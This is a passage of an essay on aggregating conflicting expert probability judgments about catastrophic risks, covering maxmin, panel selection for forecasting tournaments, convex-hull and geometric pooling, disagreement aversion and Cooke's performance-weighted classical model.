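
### What people do when experts conflict

Berger and Bosetti found that most people do not treat a contradiction between two experts as an even chance, and there are several possible explanations. Someone who hears two experts contradict each other about an urn knows that at least one is wrong, and may sensibly trust both less. So8res points out that people are also wary of bets in general, because whoever offers a bet may know more than they do, and that a Bayesian with the same suspicion would refuse the same bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the preferences in Ellsberg's urn problems are robust, though some experiments suggest that they are rarer than most people assume.

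Maxmin would also treat alike some situations that people might not. If one expert says 1% and another says 5%, the range is 1% to 5%, just as it is if both say "somewhere between 1% and 5%". Maxmin therefore gives the same answer in both cases for a choice that depends only on this probability. A person who found the open disagreement more worrying would depart from maxmin over that range, but might have a good reason, such as doubt about the experts' competence. Experiments can show that people do this, but not whether their reasons are good.

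### Which disagreements belong in the set

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two meanings of a range of probabilities. The range may describe a single credence that nobody has measured exactly, or a state of mind in which several probabilities are permissible. Only the second calls for a decision rule such as maxmin. The spread between forecasters reflects both, along with many other factors.

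Noise in reporting belongs to the first kind. Suppose that ten experts would all settle on 1% if they thought carefully, but that in a hurry each is equally likely to write 0.33%, 1% or 3%. The chance that at least one of them writes 3% is 98%. A decision maker who applied maxmin to the ten answers would therefore almost always use 3%, and the most they would pay for the measure in the running example would rise from 10 billion dollars to 30 billion. Asking more people makes this worse. The remedy is to ask the same people again or to take a median, since the errors tend to cancel out.

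Differences in definition also call for better questions. In the previous section's example, the same forecaster could report 20% for an AI takeover and 5% under the narrower 2023 definition. If the highest probability in a set for the narrower outcome is otherwise 5%, adding the 20% would quadruple the most a maxmin decision maker would pay, only because the two figures use different definitions.

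When experts have seen different evidence, they should share it before anyone builds a set. Suppose two experts both say 1%, and then one reads a classified report and moves to 4%. The set now runs from 1% to 4%. If the other expert read the report and reacted the same way, the set would shrink to 4% alone. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that their method treats these cases differently, because private information is not yet common ground. But a decision maker who trusts the first expert's reading of the report has no reason to keep 1% in the set. Sometimes experts can't share their evidence, as with dangerous details about pathogens, and then the Bayesian approach of treating a forecast as evidence makes more sense. A range is still justified if nobody can say how much weight the hidden evidence deserves.

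Differences in background assumptions are the strongest reason to use a set of probabilities rather than an average. Levi (2002) distinguishes a person's evidence from the standard they use to turn it into probabilities. Two people with the same evidence can still disagree if their standards differ. The 2023 project on AI risk seems to have found such a case. After weeks of discussion using a common definition, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The groups' different starting assumptions seem to explain much of the gap.

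A Bayesian can still combine the two by giving each starting point a probability. Equal weights yield about 10%, but a weight of 20% on the concerned group's view yields 4%, and a weight of 80% yields 16%. The evidence did not resolve the original dispute, so it is unlikely to determine the weights. Choosing one weighting takes a side in the dispute, which Levi's suspension of judgment is meant to avoid.

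However, a persistent disagreement does not by itself make both positions permissible. People can also keep disagreeing because they seek out evidence that confirms their views, as may have happened in the 2022 tournament. Before both figures go into the set, someone has to judge that each starting point is a reasonable way to read the evidence.

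## Whose judgments should bound the range?

Deciding which readings of the evidence are reasonable often means deciding whom to ask. The $10 billion measure in the running example is worth buying only if the risk exceeds 1%. A maxmin decision maker who uses only the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) therefore declines it, while one who adds the AI experts' median (3%) buys it. Both would buy the measure if it cost less than $3.8 billion, and neither would if it cost more than $30 billion. At any price in between, the choice of panel determines the decision before anyone picks a formula for combining the answers.

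In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. Karger advised working through the decision with each group's figures and being less sure of any conclusion that changes with the group. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two, since both groups' figures could be too high or too low.

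### Candidates for the panel

Specialists know the mechanisms of a risk, but no single profession studies every part of a catastrophe. A machine-learning researcher may understand what future AI systems could do without knowing much about weapons, wars or how governments respond to emergencies. A virologist may know which pathogens could spread but not who would want to release one. The tournament had only twelve specialists in biological risks. Karger called "expert" a "very amorphous concept", and the tournament's experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology.

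AI safety researchers have spent the most time studying how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including failures with no precedent for outsiders to look up. But, like the attendees of the 2026 summit, they mostly chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Someone who expects powerful AI to be centuries away, or who worries mainly about its present harms, is unlikely to join them. Staff at AI companies may instead be skewed toward less concern, because some people who fear the technology refuse to build it.

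Machine-learning researchers as a whole are easier to define. AI Impacts surveys authors from leading venues, so readers know which population the answers should represent, and Karger conceded that the tournament lacked this advantage. But publishing on image recognition doesn't qualify someone to forecast extinction, and the researchers who respond may not be representative. Only about 17% replied to the 2022 survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, researchers in theoretical AI were more likely than others to answer a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and also more likely to be worried.

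Superforecasters usually have no career at stake, but their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years, where there is often a historical base rate. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to very unlikely events. Karger explained that this is hard to test because if one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it does not happen, the outcome barely distinguishes them. On the tournament's near-term questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

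Members of the public would bear the losses, so they have a strong claim to a say in how much to spend on caution, but a much weaker claim to set the probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and about one in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of rare events. For the measure in the running example, the first answer would justify paying $50 billion and the second about $67,000. Nobody has established how much such changes in the question affect experts and superforecasters, though one of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller for them.

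AI systems are the newest candidates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI forecaster as a leading commercial model plus a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process with prompts and tools. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. They held the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

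These results are a good reason to consult AI forecasters, but someone has to choose which ones. In a separate contest, a team of the ten best bots was statistically indistinguishable from ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did far worse (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Many bots also run on the same few underlying models, so their agreement is weak evidence. On extinction, where no track record exists, a model trained on human writing may just repeat the estimates in its training data. A developer can also create a new panel member in an afternoon by rewriting the prompts. However, a researcher can ask a bot the same question in a hundred different wordings and measure how much its answers vary, which would be impractical with a human expert.

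### Who accepts the invitation

The tournament's organisers recruited experts by writing to university departments, company laboratories and groups working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts selected, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority.

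Karger described the experts as a convenience sample and thought that people at both extremes had stayed away. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. If both extremes were underrepresented, opinion is even more divided than the tournament's results show.

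Of those who signed up, only 39 of the 80 experts (49%) completed all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters (81%). Karger considered this a big problem for measuring changes of mind but not for the overall level of the forecasts, because participants first answered independently and those who stayed mostly changed little. That seems fair for most questions, but the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first round to 3% at the end. Karger suggested that persuasion or the news might have caused the fall, and the loss of so many experts could also have contributed by changing who was answering. Anyone who takes the upper probability from this group therefore has to choose between 6% and 3%.

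The institute recruited its later panel, known as LEAP, more systematically. It set out to find the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, and drew up lists for four communities:

- **Computer scientists:** highly cited authors and the lead authors of top-rated conference papers.
- **Economists:** authors of widely cited work on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent economists.
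- **Industry:** contributors to leading models and technical staff at well-funded AI companies.
- **Policy:** research staff at think tanks that work on AI.

Participants could also recommend others, and the organisers asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

These rules select people for prominence rather than for knowledge of catastrophes. LEAP has no category for virologists or epidemiologists, yet in its ninth wave the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about a catastrophe from any source. Of the 4,013 people on the expanded lists, 280 (7%) took part, including about 11% of policy staff and 3.5% of those from industry. In the first wave, 67% of respondents lived in North America. By comparison, the 272 experts in MIT's study of AI risks came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic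 by 2030, Experts Warn*.

LEAP's organisers compared the people who responded with those they had invited. By a deliberately broad definition, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI laboratories, against 18% of invitees. When the organisers reweighted the answers, the effective altruists' share fell to 12% and the aggregate forecasts hardly changed.

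This is reassuring about LEAP's medians, although the test covered forecasts of AI's progress and adoption, and effective altruists may differ more from other people about catastrophe. It isn't reassuring about a set built from individual answers, because halving a respondent's weight doesn't change their credence. If that credence is the highest on the panel, it still sets the upper probability.

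One critic of the survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security said that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, recommended memos that promoted it, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the selection was fair for an event about existential risk, that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got priority, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

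The reply is stronger on the memos than on the invitations. A second critic pointed out that several groups outside the cluster also worry about existential risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and some academic machine-learning researchers. Inviting more of them might have shifted the median of 25%, but it could hardly have raised the top of the range, since one answer was already 95%.

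### How one member can set the bound

If a share s of the people eligible for a panel hold an extreme view, and the organisers draw n of them at random, the chance that at least one extreme member ends up on the panel is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

In the tournament, about one forecaster in twenty put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 37% or more. A panel of twelve drawn from the same pool would have a 46% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 59 would have a 95% chance. If people with extreme views were twice as likely to accept an invitation, so that they made up a tenth of those available, the chance for the panel of twelve would rise to 72%. Adding one such person would barely change the panel's median, but under maxmin it could raise the upper probability from 3% to 37%.

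The people on such a panel also have unequal power. A member who wants more spending can raise the upper probability by giving a higher number, but sceptics who answer 0.01% have no effect on it, however many there are. Someone lobbying for $100 billion to be spent on the measure needs only one panellist at 10%, and can get one without any dishonesty by nominating a person who sincerely holds that view. The sceptics' best response is to keep that person out, so the dispute becomes about who sits on the panel instead of the evidence. Bewley's rule gives the advantage to the sceptics, because it lets the lowest probability block a departure from the status quo. Under that rule, any one of the seven tournament participants who answered exactly zero could veto every measure that costs anything.

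Paying forecasters for accuracy normally discourages exaggeration, but those who correctly predict human extinction cannot be paid. LEAP's organisers acknowledge that even thoughtful respondents may use a survey to express preferences instead of beliefs. This problem is probably smaller in the existing panels than it would be in practice, because their members had no reason to think that the highest answer would determine a budget.

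Organisers can influence the bound through the material they give participants as well as through whom they invite. The tournament's background material on AI listed earlier estimates, most of them around 5% and none above 10%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had been unwilling to go above 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable estimate.

### What the remedies give up

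Fixing the membership rules before collecting any estimates prevents organisers from adding or removing people because of their answers. LEAP comes closest to this, with rules as specific as inviting the 200 most-cited authors in AI. But even LEAP had to extend its lists to get enough participants, so the rules need to cover refusals and dropouts. Fixed rules also exclude any relevant specialist whom nobody thought of at the start. And whoever writes the rules can still predict the effect of including safety researchers or superforecasters, because everyone knows roughly what each group thinks.

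Requiring published reasons makes it harder to enter a number merely to move the bound. It also exposes mistakes. Participants in the tournament recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible if the later period includes the earlier one. Readers can also see when an opinion is borrowed. Karger remembered an expert who relied on Toby Ord's estimate, and a superforecaster who objected that this was just one philosopher's belief. But the requirement excludes people who cannot explain themselves in public, such as officials with classified information and biologists who know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Someone must also judge the reasons, and that person gains some of the power that the extreme member loses. The reasons would also need to be longer than a brief comment. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words per forecast, which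 is hardly enough to defend a 37% chance of extinction.

Using group medians instead of individual answers is the strongest protection against a single extreme member. If five newcomers all answered 90%, the median of a 30-person group would move only to about the 58th percentile of the original answers. But medians hide disagreement within groups. On LEAP's early questions, the four communities differed little, yet differences between individuals accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Using medians also shifts the argument to how groups are defined, because a small faction recognized as a separate group gets its own median. AI forecasters raise the same problem, and treating a preselected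 team of bots as one group is safer than counting each bot separately when setting the bound.

Balancing a panel by viewpoint ensures that it includes people from both sides. For the 2023 project on AI risk, the organisers took sceptics mainly from tournament participants with very low forecasts. They found concerned participants through recommendations from effective altruists and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This was sensible for studying why people disagree, but using such a panel to bound a range is circular because the organisers chose people for their answers. Viewpoint also overlapped with profession, which left almost no room for a sceptical AI specialist who was not a superforecaster. Balance does not restrain maxmin either, since eleven sceptics cannot lower a bound that one concerned participant has set. LEAP's request for names on both sides is a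 milder version that does not select people by their forecasts, but it depends on participants knowing their opponents.

For a public decision, the safest starting point seems to be bounding the range with group medians and fixing the membership rules in advance, so that no individual can set the bound just by joining a group. To keep well-founded minority views, the decision maker could still include an individual estimate above the medians if its author published the reasoning and reviewers from more than one group found it a reasonable reading of the evidence. An expert who estimates 37% would then have to persuade some people who disagree with that figure that it should be included.

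## How do separate expert opinions become one set?

Once a decision maker has a panel and each member's probability distribution, a simple way to combine them is to take their convex hull. If the experts hold the distributions P₁ to Pₙ, the hull contains every weighted average of the form

P = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₙPₙ,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights sum to one.

For a single event, the hull is the interval from the lowest credence to the highest. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Any weighted average of these figures lies between 20% and 70%, and any value in that range can be reached with some choice of weights. For example, weights of 0.6 on the lowest figure and 0.4 on the highest give 40%.

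With several events, the hull is smaller than the set of distributions that separate intervals would allow. Suppose expert A gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 20% and a pandemic catastrophe 10%, while expert B gives them 2% and 1%. The intervals run from 2% to 20% and from 1% to 10%, but no distribution in the hull combines 20% for AI with 1% for a pandemic. If A's weight is w, the two probabilities are 2% + 18%w and 1% + 9%w, so they rise together. A and B agree that an AI catastrophe is twice as likely as a pandemic one, and this ratio holds for every distribution in the hull but not for every combination the intervals allow.

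### Sets of weights

The hull does not depend on how many experts hold each view. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, give the example of nine experts who put an event at 40% and one who puts it at 10%. The hull is the interval from 10% to 40%, and it would be the same if nine had said 10% and one had said 40%.

One proposal is for the decision maker to choose a set of weightings, Λ, and include only the averages that use a weighting from Λ. If Λ contains every possible weighting, the result is the full convex hull, and if it contains only one, the result is a linear pool, which is a single distribution. Anything in between leaves some doubt about whom to trust but still takes into account how many experts hold each view. Suppose each of ten experts must get between 5% and 20% of the weight. The range is then 34% to 38.5% when nine experts say 40%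 and one says 10%, and 11.5% to 16% when nine say 10% and one says 40%. Such limits need a separate justification, which the experts' track records may help provide.

The main argument for using averages comes from unanimity. If the decision maker and the experts each have a single prior, and the decision maker ranks one option at least as high as another whenever all the experts do, whatever the utilities, then the decision maker's prior must be a weighted average of the experts' priors. Crès and colleagues extend this result to maxmin. Each expert i has a set of priors, Cᵢ, which may contain only one. The experts and the decision maker share a utility function and all follow maxmin, so expert i values an option f at Jᵢ(f), its lowest expected utility over Cᵢ. The decision maker values it at J₀(f).

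Their condition compares f with a weighted average of the values of other options, f₁ to fₘ, where the weights α are non-negative and sum to one. If

Jᵢ(f) ≥ α₁Jᵢ(f₁) + … + αₘJᵢ(fₘ) for every expert i,

then the same inequality must hold for J₀. They prove that this condition holds exactly when there is a closed, convex set of weights Λ such that

J₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of [λ₁J₁(f) + … + λₙJₙ(f)].

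Equivalently, the decision maker's set of priors consists of all averages λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, with the weights from Λ and each pᵢ from Cᵢ. Each expert can report one value per option instead of revealing their priors, and the decision maker takes the worst average of those values that the weights in Λ allow. Each weight can also be read as the probability that the corresponding expert is the one who is right.

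If the right-hand side contains only one option, the condition is ordinary unanimity, which is weaker than the general condition. Suppose one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the opposite. A decision maker who adopts the only probability both allow, exactly 50%, never overrules a unanimous ranking. But the decision maker then has a precise credence even though each expert was unsure, and Crès and colleagues designed their stronger condition to rule this out.

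When every expert has a single prior, as in most forecasting studies, ordinary unanimity implies the stronger condition. Each expert then values a lottery among several options at the average of that expert's values for the options, so unanimity applies to the lottery. The stronger condition follows because a maxmin decision maker never values a lottery below the average value of its components.

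Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, arrives at the same rule by requiring a procedure that works for any opinions the experts might report. Besides ordinary unanimity, Hill requires the decision maker's value for an option to depend only on the experts' values for that option. These two conditions hold exactly when the decision maker uses a set of weights, and that set is unique. The same weights apply whatever the experts say, so the decision maker can't reduce an expert's weight for giving an extreme answer.

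Hill's theorem applies only when there are at least three possible states, and a yes-or-no question about one catastrophe has only two. With two states, a panel of three or more experts could instead use the midpoint between its lowest and highest credences. This satisfies both of Hill's conditions, but no fixed set of weights produces it. The theorem does apply once the experts have to consider two kinds of catastrophe or distinguish extinction from a lesser disaster.

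These results assume that the experts share the decision maker's goals. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, consider a society that follows maxmin and whose members differ in both tastes and beliefs. Two unanimity-type conditions hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of their beliefs. Society then "does not add ambiguity beyond disagreement on beliefs". If society also rules out no member's belief, its set must be the whole convex hull of those beliefs.

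Apart from that last case, Alon and Gayer's result limits how large the group's set can be but not how small, since a set inside the hull may ignore some people's views entirely. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, look for a lower limit by treating reluctance to judge as information. On their approach, if nobody in a group is prepared to say that one option is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

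In one of Kurata and Nakamura's examples, a reform would bring Ann and Bob 30 units of utility each in state A and lose them 70 each in state B, so it breaks even if A has a probability of 70%. Ann puts the probability of A between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Under Bewley's rule, which requires an option to be better under every prior, neither endorses the reform. A group whose only prior was 80% would endorse it, even though 80% lies inside the hull. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, to rule this out in general, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the chosen priors for every way of choosing one prior from each member.

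This minimum requirement is very weak when each expert has a single prior. Only one combination of priors is then possible, and any linear pool satisfies the requirement, even one that puts all the weight on one person. A panel split between 0.1% and 20% could still adopt 0.1% alone.

### When experts agree for incompatible reasons

People can agree on a choice because they hold conflicting beliefs, which economists call spurious unanimity. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) recounts an example from Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel because each expects to win. Society has no reason to endorse their agreement, because at least one of them is wrong.

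The duellists have different goals, but Bommier and colleagues argue that agreement can be spurious even among experts who share the decision maker's goals. In their example, a chief executive is considering a project that could gain 10, lose 10 or break even. One expert is certain that it will break even. Another sees an even chance of gaining or losing 10. Both put its expected return at zero, so both think it exactly as good as doing nothing, and under unanimity the executive must be indifferent as well. But a cautious executive might fear that the first expert is right that the project can't make money and the second is right that it could easily lose some.

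A choice about catastrophes can have the same structure. Suppose that a collapse of civilization would cost 10 trillion dollars and extinction 100 trillion. Without a proposed safety programme, experts C and D both put the chance of collapse at 10.5% and the chance of extinction at zero. C thinks the programme would eliminate the danger of collapse but create a 1% chance of extinction. D thinks it would lower the chance of collapse to 10% and could not cause extinction. For both, the expected loss is 1.05 trillion dollars without the programme and 1 trillion with it, so both favour it. Every weighted average of their views also gives an expected loss of 1 trillion with the programme, so the decision maker approves it whatever the set of weights.

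Bommier and colleagues propose a rule under which the decision maker can reject the programme. For each level of severity, the decision maker combines the experts' probabilities of an outcome at least that bad, leaning toward the more pessimistic figure. The most cautious version uses D's 10% for collapse or worse and C's 1% for extinction. This gives a 9% chance of collapse without extinction and a 1% chance of extinction. The expected loss is 1.9 trillion dollars, so the decision maker rejects the programme.

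The rule still satisfies a weaker form of unanimity. Suppose every expert thinks that, for each level of severity, one option is no more likely than another to lead to an outcome at least that bad. The decision maker must then rank the first option at least as high as the second. C and D's agreement does not meet this condition, because C thinks the programme raises the chance of extinction.

The case for requiring full unanimity depends on whether one of the experts is right. Bommier and colleagues concede that unanimity would be natural if one of the experts were certainly right, since the programme would then be the better choice whichever expert that was. But they think conflicting opinions often mean that nobody is quite right. This is plausible for existential risks, because the experts' models are crude and mostly untested.

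They also show that the usual rules can react oddly to disagreement. In their climate example, the expert who expects the worse future also thinks cutting emissions would help less. A decision maker who becomes more averse to ambiguity in the standard way gives that expert more weight and therefore cuts emissions less. Under the new rule, a decision maker who becomes more averse to disagreement cuts emissions more, and may cut them more than either expert would choose. The authors accept that going beyond both experts would be hard to defend if one of them were known to be right.

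Disagreement aversion does not always favour precaution, though. It counts against any option whose consequences the experts dispute. My example gave doing nothing an advantage because I assumed that C and D agree about its consequences.

Forecasters of existential risk disagree most about what will happen if nobody acts, so the rule may well count against inaction. The rule changes nothing for the 10-billion-dollar measure in the running example, because each option there has only two possible outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe. With two outcomes, the most cautious version of the rule gives the same answer as maxmin over the experts' priors.

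Experts can also agree on a probability that their combined evidence would show to be wrong. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato named this problem "complementary ignorance", and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* illustrates it with a horse race. Three horses start with equal chances. One expert learns privately that horse 1 has lost, and another learns privately that horse 2 has. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of 50%, as does every distribution in the hull, although the experts' combined evidence proves that horse 3 won. This is another reason for experts to share their evidence first.

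### Mixtures that no expert believes

Averaging the two meteorologists' forecasts linked the coin to the rain, and the averages in the hull raise the same problem. Suppose that A and B both consider AI and pandemic catastrophes independent. The probability of both catastrophes is then 20% × 10% = 2% for A and 2% × 1% = 0.02% for B. The table shows their full distributions, the equal mixture, and a geometric pool, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

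| Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Equal mixture | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both catastrophes | 2% | 0.02% | 1.01% | 0.22% |
| AI catastrophe only | 18% | 1.98% | 9.99% | 6.45% |
| Pandemic catastrophe only | 8% | 0.98% | 4.49% | 3.03% |
| Neither | 72% | 97.02% | 84.51% | 90.31% |

In the equal mixture, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 11% and a pandemic one 5.5%. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 11% × 5.5% = 0.605%, but the mixture gives 1.01%. For a mixture with weight w on A, the excess is

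w(1 − w) × (20% − 2%) × (10% − 1%),

which is 0.405 percentage points when w is one half. It disappears only if one expert gets all the weight, or if the experts agree about at least one of the two risks.

The difference can affect spending decisions. A network of shelters that would prevent a tenth of a $10 trillion loss, but only if both catastrophes struck, would be worth $10.1 billion under the mixture and about $6 billion if the risks were independent.

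In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) object that convex sets cannot accommodate various natural constraints and may expose their users to something like a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. They prefer sets that need not be convex. The simplest such set contains the experts' own distributions and no averages of them. Each of these distributions treats the two catastrophes as independent. Elkin and Pettigrew find that this set meets all the criteria they consider for combining opinions, but the convex hull does not meet them all.

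Isaac Levi argued that people who suspend judgment between two views should not rule out the averages in advance, because the averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict" (quoted in Stewart and Ojea Quintana). This argument is persuasive when the experts disagree about one number. It is less persuasive here, because A and B have no conflict about independence to resolve.

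Geometric pooling preserves independence in this case. It gives a 6.67% probability to an AI catastrophe and 3.24% to a pandemic catastrophe, and their product is the 0.22% in the table. It would also identify the winner in the horse race. But Elkin and Pettigrew report that no rule of this type preserves independence in general, unless it copies one expert.

The result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely the experts divide the outcomes. Suppose two experts both give an AI catastrophe a 10% probability, but one splits this into 9% for misuse and 1% for loss of control, and the other does the reverse. Pooling these detailed outcomes geometrically gives an AI catastrophe a probability of only 6.25%. If any expert gives an outcome a probability of zero, its pooled probability is also zero.

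Under plain maxmin, the dispute over convexity makes no difference to the decision. The expected utility of an option under a mixture is the same mixture of its expected utilities under the experts' distributions:

E_P[u(f)] = λ₁E_P₁[u(f)] + … + λₙE_Pₙ[u(f)].

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so adding mixtures never creates a new worst case. For the shelters, the worst case is A's 2% with or without the mixtures. Every option keeps its value, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true under alpha-maxmin, because an average can't exceed the highest number either.

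The mixtures do matter under the more permissive rule that allows any option that is best according to at least one prior. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars. A strong measure costs $100 billion and removes the risk, and a moderate one costs $30 billion and halves it. Doing nothing is best at B's probability of 2%, and the strong measure is best at A's 20%. The moderate measure is best only between 6% and 14%, so the rule allows it if the set includes the mixtures but not if the set contains only A's and B's distributions. Maxmin selects the strong measure in both cases.

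Even the full hull preserves independence in one sense. If an AI catastrophe happened, A would still give a pandemic catastrophe 10% and B would still give it 1%. The range across the hull would therefore stay at 1% to 10%, although the probability of a pandemic catastrophe would change in nearly every mixture inside it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a sensible way to extend independence to sets.

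That protection disappears once the decision maker restricts the weights. Suppose A's weight must lie between 40% and 60%. The probability of a pandemic catastrophe then ranges from 4.6% to 6.4%. A thought an AI catastrophe ten times as likely as B did, so if one occurred, A's weight would rise and the pandemic range would move to between 8.8% and 9.4%. Dropping the mixtures would not help, because every distribution in the restricted set is a mixture. Anyone who narrows the hull by weighting the experts therefore has to accept that one disaster would change their estimate of the other, even if every expert on the panel thinks the two are unrelated.

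## Can track records decide which experts count?

A decision maker who restricts the weights on a panel of experts needs a reason to trust some members more than others, and past accuracy is the obvious one. The best-known procedure for turning accuracy into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. It produces a single distribution, but a decision maker can instead use track records to narrow the range of weights and keep a set of distributions.

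### How the classical model sets weights

The analyst asks each expert about the quantities of interest and also asks seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts give a low value that they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

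The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. Let N be the number of seed questions, pₖ the stated probability of bin k and sₖ the share of true answers that fall in it. The mismatch is

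T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Analysts calculate it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the cautious expert, one true answer falls below the low value, four fall in each middle bin and one falls above the high value, so T is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. For the overconfident expert, three fall below the low value, two in each middle bin and three above the high value, so T is 15 and the score is about 0.002.

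An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards precision. For each seed question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that range that bin k occupies, the information score is the average over the questions of

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

If the range runs from 0 to 100 and the cautious expert answers 20, 50 and 80, her information score is 0.23. The overconfident expert, who answers 35, 50 and 65, scores 0.79.

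An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If these answers are typical, the overconfident expert gets less than 1% of the weight despite being more precise. The model usually also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting average of the experts' distributions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose average scores best.

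### Does the weighting work?

In early tests, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those tests scored the weights on the same seed questions, and with the same formula, used to set them. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score them on the others.

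Early results from that kind of test were mixed. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) review an analysis by Clemen, who left out one seed question at a time. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke object that leaving out a question an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the combined forecast has to predict the answer to that question. They prefer to set the weights on 80% of the questions and test them on the rest. With this method, performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies, a count that Cooke and colleagues later updated to 42 of 49.

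Most of the gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions, which were slightly less reliable than the equally weighted ones. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but less attractive to someone building a set of priors for a catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the probability that matters.

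Experts seem to differ in skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. To test whether luck explained the differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If it did, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke is an author of both validation papers, but the data are public, so others can repeat the tests.

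It is harder to tell which experts are skilled. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a criticism by Bolger and Rowe that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 questions. Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might gain by misreporting. Colson and Cooke answer that the full weighting scheme, with its cutoff, rewards honesty in the long run, but a dozen questions is too few to count as a long run.

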